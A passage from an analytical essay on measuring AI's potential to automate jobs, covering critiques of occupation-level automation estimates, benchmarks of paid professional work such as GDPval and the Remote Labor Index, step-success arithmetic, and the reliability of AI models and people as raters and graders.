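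The binary model may also have been overconfident because it had too few labels. It has about 70 coefficients, for 40 tasks and various characteristics of the worker, job and firm, but only 45 labelled occupations. With so few labels, a model can easily fit chance patterns in the sample and give probabilities that are too extreme. At 90% agreement, the 57% figure depends on a dozen occupations.

Lorenz and colleagues think the lower shares are more plausible, partly because the fractional model predicted held-out data better. Its predictions correlated at 0.68 with the actual values, compared with slightly more than 0.6 for the binary models. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because the fractional model had to predict vote shares and the binary models yes-or-no labels, for different sets of occupations.

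### What the two comparisons leave open

Both Arntz et al. and Lorenz et al. switched a fractional model from individual tasks to occupation medians. The high-risk share rose from 9% to 38% in the American comparison, but only from 12% to 20% in the Austrian one.

One possible reason is that the studies trained their models on different data. Frey and Osborne's probabilities, which Arntz and colleagues used, are mostly near 0 or 1. The Austrian votes are more evenly spread, and only 18 of the 99 occupations had more than 70% yes votes to begin with. Another possible reason is that Lorenz and colleagues seem to have estimated their model again with the median tasks, while Arntz and colleagues kept the old coefficients. The studies also cover different countries.

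Other studies complicate both explanations. Nedelkoska and Quintini used yes-or-no labels and individual tasks, the combination that gave 45% in Austria, and got 10% for the United States. A binary model therefore doesn't always produce a high share. They used a short list of questions about bottlenecks, while Lorenz and colleagues used about 70 predictors, and a model with less information tends to give less extreme probabilities.

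Arntz and colleagues also cite a study that scored occupations but still produced a low figure. Dengler and Matthes classified 8,000 tasks in a German database of occupations as automatable or not, and found that 15% of German workers were in occupations with a high share of automatable tasks. Arntz and colleagues suggest that this resembles their own 12% for Germany because the database distinguishes about 4,000 occupations, which makes each one almost as specific as a job. That may be right, but Dengler and Matthes also used a different measure, the share of an occupation's tasks that machines can do rather than the probability that the whole occupation is automatable.

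Neither the American nor the Austrian comparison therefore shows how much of the fall from 47% to 9% comes from differences within occupations. Finding out would require fitting both kinds of model to the original 70 labels, using individual and occupation-level task data from the same survey. Even that would not show whether the differences between workers are real or come from the way they fill in questionnaires. To test that, experts would need to label a sample of individual jobs directly, so that two bookkeeping clerks could get different labels.

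### The same average, a different headline

The high-risk share can change a great deal even if the average score stays the same. Beta distributions, which describe values between 0 and 1, can illustrate this. Beta(½, ½) and Beta(8, 8) both have a mean of 0.5, but the first is U-shaped, with most scores near 0 or 1, roughly as in Frey and Osborne's results, while the second is bell-shaped, with most scores near the middle, as in the fractional models.

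For the U-shaped distribution, the share of scores above 0.7 is

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.37$$

For the bell-shaped one, it is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{15-k} \approx 0.05$$

Under one distribution, 37% of jobs are at high risk, compared with 5% under the other. If we treat the scores as probabilities, the expected number of automatable jobs is the same under both, at half of all jobs. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two headline shares would also be the same.

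Even a model that isn't especially bad can turn the U-shaped distribution into something like the bell-shaped one. The variance of a Beta($a$, $a$) distribution is $1/(4(2a+1))$, which is 1/8 for the U-shaped one and 1/68 for the bell-shaped one. Suppose the original scores are U-shaped and a survey explains 12% of their variance. By the variance formula given earlier, the predictions will then have about the same variance as Beta(8, 8). If they are also bell-shaped, the headline share will fall from 37% to about 5% without any change in the jobs or the machines.

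Frey and Osborne's high share could be wrong for the opposite reason. Their model was trained only on clear cases, which may have made it overconfident and pushed its scores too close to 0 and 1. We should trust the distribution whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the jobs with a score of 0.8 are automatable. Nobody can check this without knowing which jobs are automatable.

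### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey responded to both lower estimates in April 2018. They objected first to the 9% study's use of personal characteristics. By that study's logic, they wrote, a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her work to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They are right that a car's ability to drive itself has nothing to do with who used to drive it. Income and education can still be indirect evidence of tasks the survey missed, since a highly paid accountant probably spends more time advising clients. But a model that uses them this way shouldn't also lower a taxi driver's risk score for having a doctorate.

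The objection does little to explain the 9%, however. Osborne and Frey suggest that the OECD study may have found a larger share, an average of 14% across 32 countries, because it left out demographic variables. But for the United States, leaving those variables out gave 10%. The worker's sex may hardly matter, since its effect was close to zero in Lorenz and colleagues' models once they accounted for tasks, education and the other characteristics.

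Osborne and Frey also argue that their model is more accurate than the OECD's, because it predicted hidden labels with a higher AUC. This is a good reason to prefer their model for ranking occupations from least to most automatable, but not a reason to prefer 47% to 14%, because the AUC depends only on the ranking.

Moving each of Frey and Osborne's probabilities halfway towards 0.5 turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.3. The occupations stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but only those that were above 0.9 now exceed the 0.7 cut-off. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, that reduces the high-risk share from 48% to 31%. Because the AUC depends only on the order, it is weak evidence of whether such extreme probabilities were justified. The hidden labels describe occupations, so the test also can't measure how well a model predicts that one clerk's job is harder to automate than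 another's.

Osborne and Frey also doubt that workers in the same occupation differ enough to matter. They find it hard to believe that truck drivers' tasks vary greatly, and asked the OECD to publish the distribution of exposed workers by occupation. The request was reasonable, because if the model classes half of all truck drivers as safe from self-driving trucks, readers should be able to see this and ask why. The research institute ZEW offers occupation-level estimates from Arntz and colleagues' 2017 paper for download, which help readers check the 9% figure but not the 14%. Truck drivers and cashiers are favourable examples for Osborne and Frey, though, because tasks vary more among bookkeeping clerks and presumably among managers.

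Their best point is that firms can change the tasks. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on the soil and the weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. Similarly, a firm that wants to automate its bookkeeping can stop asking clerks to answer the telephone or go over invoices with colleagues. If a clerk's score is below 0.7 only because of a task that the firm could drop or give to someone else, the 9% and 14% figures underestimate what machines could eventually do.

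Reorganization can also keep people in work. Arntz and colleagues give the example of bank tellers, whose numbers rose as cash machines spread, because tellers became more valuable for other tasks, such as serving small businesses. They also cite Spitz-Oener's finding that less than 1% of the decline in routine cognitive tasks in Germany between 1979 and 1999 came from the shrinking of occupations heavy in such tasks. Nearly all of it came from workers doing fewer of them within their occupations. We can't tell from a survey of what clerks do today whether firms will use the next machine to remove the clerks' remaining tasks or to give them more time for those tasks.

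## Choosing the unit: test items, tasks, projects and jobs

Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations, and their critics scored each worker's job. Anyone turning AI test results into a claim about work must also choose a unit, which is easier after writing the claim down. They should score the largest unit that the claim needs. A set of test items is enough to support "AI can spot a duplicated payment". "AI can reconcile a month's bank account" requires testing the whole reconciliation, and "AI can keep a small firm's books" requires testing a full month's books from one system, with all the parts judged together. Testing at that size is slow and expensive. If nobody can pay for it, the claim should be narrowed to what was tested.

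Smaller units leave out parts of the work. In a bookkeeping test item, someone has already decided that the March bank statement needs checking, found it and supplied it with the right ledger. A task, such as reconciling the whole account, involves more searching, but test writers usually still supply the files and describe the finished product. A project, such as closing the month's books, also requires the parts to be consistent, so a correction in the ledger has to appear in the tax return too. Even a project can leave out other people, such as a supplier who has to resend an invoice or an owner who changes the instructions halfway through. A clerk's job includes all of this, plus deciding what to do first and answering for the result if the tax office questions it a year later.

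### Two evaluations of paid work

In autumn 2025, two research teams published benchmarks made from paid professional work. The best AI system scored 47.6% on one and 2.5% on the other.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The OpenAI team took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each. An occupation counted as mostly digital if OpenAI's GPT-4o classed at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks as digital, weighted by their relevance, importance and frequency. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some files, and a deliverable that the professional produced. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*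 (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet and look up the relevant World Health Organization standards.

The launch scores cover 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. Experts in the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, taking over an hour per comparison. The score usually reported is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the AI's work to the professional's or called it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on this measure.

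Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that involve talking to people, proprietary software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and they put the full context into each request. To test how much the context helped, they cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out what was missing. An ordinary GDPval score therefore leaves out some of the difficulty of doing the same work in an office, where requests are rarely so complete.

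The second benchmark uses whole freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork and dropped those that didn't suit a standard test. They bought past projects from freelancers, each with a brief, the input files and the finished work. They kept 240 projects in 23 categories, chosen from 550 of these and a few dozen from other sources. Much of the work is visual or audio, such as architecture, product design, animation and music. For one project, the freelancer made a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features, which reportedly took 60 hours.

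Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. The project passes if most of them think that the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. At launch the best system was Manus, an AI agent product, which completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 completed four.

The projects are complete commissions, but they leave out coordination. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They warn that even a system that scored 100% might do worse than people at the kinds of remote work they excluded.

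Scores on both benchmarks have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% wins or ties on GDPval for that model in April. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard has the same three models at the top. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave the best score in July as 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the 16.1% figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test of Fable 5.

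| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | professional task with its files | freelance project with its files |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Origin | experts wrote tasks based on their work | freelancers sold past projects |
| Typical content | research, writing, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, design, video, audio |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours (public tasks) | 11.5 hours |
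| Pass rule | expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | as good as the freelancer's, and a client would accept it |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, mid-2026 | 84.9% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The 2026 scores in the table are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. A newer GDPval percentage is hard to find because OpenAI changed what it reports. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a July release, gives Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,748 and GPT-5.5 has 1,494, so the newer model is clearly better. But Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval-AA compares models only with each other, so its ratings don't show how often a model matches a professional. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement,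 from September, lists no GDPval result of either kind.

### Success over many steps

One bad step can spoil a project, so a system can do very well on steps and badly on projects. Suppose that closing a month's books takes 20 steps and that an AI system gets each of them right 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 steps succeed is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

At 99% per step, it is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. To complete 95% of projects, the system would need about 99.7% per step.

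Failures may not be independent, though. If the same 5% of projects go wrong at every step, the system completes 95% of projects. If each of the 20 steps fails in a different 5% of projects, every project contains a failure and the system completes none. A step score of 95% can therefore go with any project score from 0 to 95%.

Most real work probably falls somewhere in between. Suppose 90% of firms keep tidy records, on which the system gets 99% of steps right, and the other 10% keep messy ones, on which it gets only 59% right. The average step score is still 95%, but the system now completes 74% of projects, nearly all of them for the tidy firms. A tester can discover this only by running the system through whole projects and recording which failures occur together, not by testing one step from each of 20 firms.

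Checking changes these figures a great deal. Let $p$ be the chance that a step succeeds at first, $c$ the chance that a check catches a failure, and $r$ the chance that the system then repairs it. If the check never rejects good work, the chance that the step ends up right is

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,r$$

With $p = 0.95$, $c = 0.8$ and $r = 0.9$, this gives 0.986 per step and 75% over 20 independent steps, up from 36%. If the checker tends to overlook the same mistakes the system makes, and $c$ is only 0.2, the project score is 43%. The timing of the check also matters. A check at the end that catches 80% of bad projects, followed by one complete new attempt, gives 54%, because the new attempt has to get through all 20 steps again.

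The Center for AI Safety added a check of this kind to its 2026 tests. It found that AI agents overrated their own work, so it had a second agent review them. The second agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent them back for changes until the work passed its review or the money ran out. The Center says this improved results but doesn't say by how much. Testers should report this review loop with the score, since a firm that uses the same model without it may get noticeably worse work.

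When a person does the checking, it also takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long a professional would need to let a model try a task once, review the result and, if it wasn't good enough, do the task by hand:

$$E[T] = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the review time, $H$ the professional's own time and $w$ the model's win rate. A professional took 404 minutes on average and a review took 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, so on its own it was 90 times as fast as the professional. But with a win rate of 39%, the whole procedure takes about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as the professional working alone. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, trying the model first made the work slower.

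By the same formula, a model that succeeded 85% of the time would make the professional 2.3 times as fast, and a perfect one 3.6 times. A better model could not raise that limit while each review still took 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues think the formula slightly understates the speedup, because reviewers get quicker with practice. But it also leaves out the harm done when a reviewer misses a disastrous mistake. Experts who re-examined the work on which GPT-5 had lost called roughly 3% of it catastrophic, for example because it recommended fraud or gave a wrong diagnosis. That is nearly 2% of everything it produced, or four or five pieces a year for someone who handles one a day.

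### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one and 6% on the other

The gap may not mean that AI can do tasks but not projects, because the two benchmarks differ less in this respect than their names suggest. Brand and Burnham note that both give the system a single fixed request, with only the information it needs and no chance to ask questions. Some GDPval tasks take a professional several weeks.

The step arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference in scores length could explain. If each hour of human work carries the same independent risk of failure, and the score on a five-hour task is 85%, then the expected score on the median Remote Labor Index project, which takes 11.5 hours, is $0.85^{2.3}$, or 69%. With average lengths instead (7 hours for GDPval and 29 for the Remote Labor Index), the expected score is 51%. For it to fall to 6%, the projects would have to be about 17 times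 as long as the tasks.

Length may matter even less than this suggests. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken people, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. For this reason, it did not give the models a "time horizon", the length of human task that a system can reliably complete. On GDPval, however, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The kind of work can explain both results. A trained musician can transcribe music quickly but the models still fail at it, while digital art can take a person many hours and a model a few minutes. In a collection that mixes such work, length is a poor guide to difficulty, even if a longer animation is harder than a short one.

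The content of the two benchmarks is a better explanation. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or slides, which language models produce well. Most Remote Labor Index projects end in visual or audio work. The few successes at launch support this explanation, since they were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing, data collection and code for interactive charts. A simple test would compare the two benchmarks on reports and data work alone, but the Remote Labor Index has 240 projects in 23 categories, so it may contain too few of these for a precise answer.

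Some failures do come from the size of the unit. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture of it made with an image generator. The picture might have passed a test of pictures alone. Mazeika and colleagues found that, at launch, 14.8% of the AI deliverables had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next, and 35.7% were incomplete. Testers who score each file separately would miss the inconsistencies and might not notice a missing file.

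The pass rules probably explain less of the gap, because both benchmarks count a tie with the professional as a success and neither gives credit for half-finished work. Pass rules can have large effects elsewhere. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for long professional tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. The rule also matters within GDPval. When experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the professional's version, and some of them better. Counting all usable work as a success would have raised GPT-5's score from 39% to around 82%.

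A more lenient grading rule would probably raise scores less on the Remote Labor Index, where the failures reported at launch included empty files and an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. But its graders spent an average of 11 minutes on each project, compared with more than an hour on GDPval, and nobody knows how they would have judged the same work with more time.

The test conditions differed too, and they changed between 2025 and 2026. According to Brand and Burnham, the first Remote Labor Index tests gave models an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The 2026 tests allowed 24 hours and supplied more than 30 professional applications. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other models, because it costs more to run. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is therefore the combined effect of changes in the models and the test conditions.

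A third benchmark, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, shows how hard it is to isolate one cause. It contains tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours. In February 2026 the best score was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Its tasks are the shortest of the three, but the system has to find the relevant files among many irrelevant ones, which may be why it is harder than GDPval. Other possible reasons are that Mercor revised the tasks to be difficult for AI and that an AI model grades the answers against a list of required facts.

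The evidence suggests that the gap comes mainly from the kind of work, and that length and the need for consistency add to it. The existing scores can't separate these effects exactly, because neither benchmark scores the same work at both sizes. A tester could separate them by dividing each Remote Labor Index project into parts, having the same graders judge the parts separately, and comparing those scores with the score for the whole project.

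### Bottlenecks and chains

Economists have their own version of the step arithmetic. In 1993 Michael Kremer modeled production as a series of steps, where failure at any one ruins the product. He named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. David Autor applied the idea to automation in 2015. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), Autor argues that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps people still do become more valuable.

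The qualities of the steps multiply, so improving one step is worth more when the others are done well. Improving a clerk's final review is worth a lot if it is the only weak point in the accounts, but much less if the rest of the accounts are wrong half the time anyway.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) use O-ring production to study automation by AI. In their model, as summarized in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer et al., 2026), workers move the time they save to the remaining tasks, and automation comes in lumps rather than smoothly. An invented example shows how moving time can matter. A clerk has nine hours for three tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the result is the product of the three qualities. With three hours on each task, the value is $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$.

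Now a machine takes over one task at quality 2, below the clerk's 3. The clerk can spend four and a half hours on each of the other two, and the value rises to $2 \times 4.5 \times 4.5 = 40.5$. A benchmark on that one task would rank the machine below the clerk, yet the firm gains by using it. If the machine takes a second task at quality 2, the clerk has all nine hours for the last one, but the value falls to $2 \times 2 \times 9 = 36$. The machine is equally good at both tasks, so its score on a single task can't show whether it should do the second, which also depends on who does the others.

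In Demirer and co-authors' model, the order of tasks matters because AI output can go unchecked only when AI also does the next step. AI therefore saves more when the steps it can do are next to each other, so two jobs with the same share of exposed tasks can gain very different amounts.

Suppose a process has six steps of 20 minutes each, AI can do three of them in almost no time, and a person needs 10 minutes to check a result. If no two of those three steps are consecutive, the person does 60 minutes of work and three checks, which takes 90 minutes instead of 120. If all three are consecutive, the person needs only one check, and the total is 70 minutes. The average task score would be the same in both cases.

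A chain also accumulates errors, since the person sees only its final output. At 95% success per step, a chain of three fails about 14% of the time. If the person then redoes all three steps by hand, the expected total rises from 70 minutes to 79, still less than the 93 minutes for scattered steps with a separate check after each. Once success per step falls below about 74%, checking every step takes less time, even when the steps are neighbours. An improvement from 70% to 80% could therefore change how a firm organizes the work, although it would look like any other ten-point gain on a benchmark.

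### When an average of task scores misleads

Suppose $S_j$, the time-weighted average of a clerk's task scores, is 0.8. A firm then needs 80% less of the clerk's time if AI completely does the tasks that take up that 80%, nobody has to check them, the firm can pass the remaining tasks to someone else, and the amount of work stays the same. One clerk could then do what remains of five clerks' work, even though AI couldn't do the whole of anybody's job.

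Review time alone makes the average too high. On GDPval, a review took 27% as long as doing the task. If every automated task needed such a review, the clerk would still spend 20% of the original time on the remaining tasks and about 22% on reviews, so the saving would be 58% even if the AI never failed. The average is further off when the remaining tasks can't move to another person. A clerk who has to be in the shop all day to take in cash still works a full day, however much of the bookkeeping AI does.

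The average step score can overstate AI's current ability to complete whole projects and understate how fast that ability is changing. In the 20-step example, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% adds only four points to the average but increases the share of completed projects from 36% to 82%.

Firms can also redesign the work around the machine. If a business asks its suppliers for electronic invoices in a standard format, it no longer needs anyone to read scans, correct misread amounts or match names that are spelled two ways. Suppose this cuts the 20 steps to 10. At 95% per step, the system now completes 60% of projects instead of 36%, even though the AI hasn't improved. Osborne and Frey made the same point with the tractor, and it applies to benchmarks as much as to surveys of workers, because a system may fail at a task that a redesigned process doesn't contain.

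GDPval and the Remote Labor Index can't measure how AI changes what clients order, because both compare AI's work with what a professional produced in the old way. A fixed collection of past projects can't include work that clients have only just begun to order. For example, a client whose budget used to cover only one polished design might order ten rough ones and pick one, if each could be ready in an hour. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, provides some evidence that the work itself is changing. It found that clients who ask for AI combine tasks in new ways, and that these projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

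So the written claim should specify the process as well as the unit. To test "AI can close this firm's books as the clerk does now," evaluators need to use the clerk's current files and deadlines. If the claim is instead "AI could close the books if the firm reorganized," they need to let the firm change its forms, checks and division of work before the test.

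## Choosing who judges: experts, automatic graders and AI raters

A rater predicts whether AI could do a task, and a grader decides whether work that AI has already done is good enough. To predict whether AI could reconcile a month's bank account, a rater has to understand both the task and the current state of AI, while a grader with the finished reconciliation only has to understand the task. Grading finished work is therefore safer, but nobody has built tests for most of the more than 17,000 tasks in O\*NET, so studies of the whole workforce still depend on raters.

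AI researchers know what the technology can do, but they may know a job only from its description. That was the objection to the 2013 workshop's label for accountants. Practitioners know the parts of the work that the description leaves out, such as which supplier's invoices are always wrong. But they may not have tried the latest AI systems, and they have a stake in the answer. AI models can rate millions of tasks cheaply, and their training text covers almost every occupation. But most of that text is older than the newest AI systems, and it includes people's opinions about which jobs AI will take.

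Practitioners are better placed to judge AI when they are grading its output, because they no longer have to guess what it can do. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) have collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers in the relevant jobs, covering over 3,000 text-based tasks, so grading by practitioners can work on a large scale.

### From occupation labels to task labels

Five years after the 2013 study, Osborne returned to the question with a larger panel, which rated individual tasks instead of whole occupations. For *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, Duckworth, Graham and Osborne surveyed 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and related fields. Each expert saw five occupations and rated the five most important tasks of each on a four-point scale from "not automatable today" to "completely automatable today", with the option to answer "unsure". The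 survey produced 4,599 ratings of tasks from 70 occupations. An expert could now score a lawyer's study of statutes separately from representing clients in court, whereas the 2013 study had covered both with a single label of 0.

When Duckworth and colleagues combined the ratings for a task, they accounted for how much each expert tended to agree with the others. This limits the damage from careless raters, but it could also reduce the influence of the only expert who had done the job.

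A statistical model then extended the ratings to 1,753 other work activities. It gave sewing clothes a score of 4.00, or completely automatable, although factories still employ people at sewing machines. Cheap labour may partly explain why, but a panel of technologists was poorly qualified to judge how much.

Programming and technology design, the panel's own work, were among the three skills that most reduced an activity's score. Duckworth and colleagues remarked that the experts were either relatively safe from automation or badly mistaken about themselves. The experts may well have been right about the technology of 2018, which the survey asked about. But if computer scientists did underrate how easily machines could program, surveying another 156 of them would not have corrected the mistake.

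### AI models as raters

Eloundou and colleagues used both people and GPT-4 to rate tasks, and many later researchers have used AI models alone. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same tasks and instructions, taken from Eloundou and colleagues. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less exposed.

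(Averages and headline shares are easy to mix up here. The average ran from 14% to 51%, but in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin gives those two figures as shares of occupations.)

Other studies found much better agreement. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (*Nine Raters, One Index*, 2026) had nine models rate 44 tasks in each of 25 British occupation groups, then weighted the ratings by how important individual workers said each task was to their job. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, 2026) extracted 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job advertisements and had eight models score them. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (*What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, 2026) asked a slightly different question about 17,951 O\*NET tasks: how feasible it would be to train AI on each one by reinforcement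 learning, in which a system practises a task and is rewarded for success.

| Study | AI raters | Agreement between raters | Differences in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 3 | same label for 57–73% of tasks | average exposure from 0.14 to 0.51 |
| Henseke and colleagues | 9 | rank correlations of 0.74–0.92 | share of jobs above 0.5 from under 0.1% to 38% |
| Ledingham and colleagues | 8 | rank correlations of 0.71–0.87 | older versions of two models about 0.1 lower |
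| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | 3 | correlations of 0.87–0.90 for tasks, about 0.97 for occupations | average from 29 to 33 out of 100 |

The correlations measure how similarly two models order the tasks. As with Frey and Osborne's AUC, the order can stay the same while the headline share changes, for instance if one model scores every job 0.1 lower than the other. For this reason, Henseke and colleagues used only each job's rank in their later analysis. Ranks aren't enough to calculate a headline share, because the share depends on how high the scores are.

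Some of the poor agreement that Yin and co-authors found probably comes from their rubric, which asks for a single category per task. When Henseke and colleagues tried the original version of that rubric, the ratings agreed only weakly (0.57) with the same model's probability ratings. A task such as "solving problems" includes some work that AI can do and some that it can't, so two models that must choose one category may choose differently even if their assessments of the task are similar.

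The models in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* agree partly because one of their decisions was easy. They first had to say whether a task requires a body, and tasks that do scored zero. The main model put 43.9% of tasks in that group, and each pair of models agreed on the decision for about 94% or 95% of tasks. Separating physical work like roofing from office work like payroll raises the correlation without showing much about how well the models agree on office work. All three models gave computer and mathematical work the highest average of any occupation group, which is nearly the reverse of what the 2018 experts thought about programming.

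Updating a model can change its ratings as much as replacing it with a competitor's. Henseke and colleagues measured how consistently tasks ktheir order when they changed one thing at a time. Consistency was 0.89 or higher when they ran the same model again, about 0.85 when they changed the wording, 0.76 between models from different companies and 0.75 between versions of Google's Gemini. In the Civil Service study, whole-role scores from older and newer versions of the same model correlated at only 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova, compared with 0.68 for two current models from different companies.

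The older versions' lower scores may have been reasonable, since their training data described weaker AI systems. But if a researcher rates jobs with one model in 2025 and its successor in 2026, a 0.1 rise in scores could come from better AI, a change in the rater or both. Running both raters with the same written description of what AI can currently do would help to separate these causes.

### Errors that averaging reduces and errors that it doesn't

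Henseke and colleagues divide the error in a rating into parts that differ between raters and a part that all raters share. In a simplified form, rater $r$ gives a task the score

$$y_r = g + b + e_r$$

where $g$ is the correct score, $b$ is the shared error and $e_r$ is the rater's own error, which averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$. If $k$ raters err independently apart from $b$, the mean squared error of their average is

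$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Suppose the correct score is 0.4, every rater overrates the task by 0.1, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. A single rater is typically off by 0.22 (the square root of the mean squared error). Nine raters reduce this to 0.12 and a hundred to 0.102, but adding more raters can't bring it below 0.1. With a hundred raters, the average will be close to 0.5, with a standard error of only 0.02. A reader who treats that standard error as the whole uncertainty will conclude that the score is almost certainly between 0.46 and 0.54, a range that excludes the correct score.

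Averaging works well on the other part. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between tasks and not from the raters. If one rater has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ similar raters has

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

In *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026), four people scored 200 O\*NET tasks by how much each consists of producing something versus judging it. One person's scores had a reliability of 0.48, and the average of all four had 0.79, as the formula predicts. In the British study, reliability rose from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for the average of nine. These figures don't measure $b$, because an error that all raters make about the same task looks like a real difference between tasks and can even raise the reliability.

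The same caution applies when AI models agree with people. Ledingham and colleagues asked 15 experts in AI tools for the Civil Service to score 71 tasks. The experts disagreed a lot, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The average of the eight AI models correlated at 0.89 with the average of the experts, compared with 0.66 for a typical expert. That comparison favours the models because it compares an average with individuals. In a fairer comparison, groups of eight experts predicted the average of the other seven slightly better than the models did (0.89 against 0.87).

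A panel of AI models can come close to replacing a second panel of similar experts, which would save a lot of money, but it can't show that the first panel was right. Experts and models may reflect the same published opinions about AI, and Northwestern University quotes Yin and co-authors' objection that using AI to measure its own reach is circular. Adding a tenth model wouldn't solve this, though adding bookkeepers might if they make different mistakes. Testing AI on some of the tasks would be better still.

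### People and programs as graders

Graders disagree too, even with the finished work in front of them. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each comparison a score of 1 if the grader preferred the AI's version, 0 for the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores $H$ and $A$, they defined agreement as the average of

$$1 - |H - A|$$

Two human experts agreed 70.8% of the time by this measure. An automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, which looks almost as good.

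Both figures look less impressive next to the agreement that chance would produce. If AI wins half of the comparisons and nobody calls a tie, two graders who toss coins will agree 50% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement measures how much of the remaining distance the graders cover:

$$\frac{A_{\text{observed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

If graders would agree 50% of the time by chance, agreement corrected for chance is 0.42 between experts and 0.31 between the automatic grader and an expert, about a quarter lower. The true figures are probably lower, because most of the models lost more often than they won, and chance agreement is more common when results are lopsided. GPT-4o, for example, won 12.5% of its comparisons. Two graders who picked the professional's version 87.5% of the time without looking at either version would agree on 78% of those comparisons. Patwardhan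 and colleagues found the highest agreement on weak models and attribute it to their work being easier to tell apart from the professional's, but more frequent chance agreement may explain part of it.

The automatic grader also agreed less with experts when grading OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output. Using several experts per task partly cancels out individual errors, but a grader biased towards its own model family's style will repeat that bias on every task. OpenAI's grader couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access or a programming language it couldn't run. OpenAI still recommends using human experts to grade GDPval.

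### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

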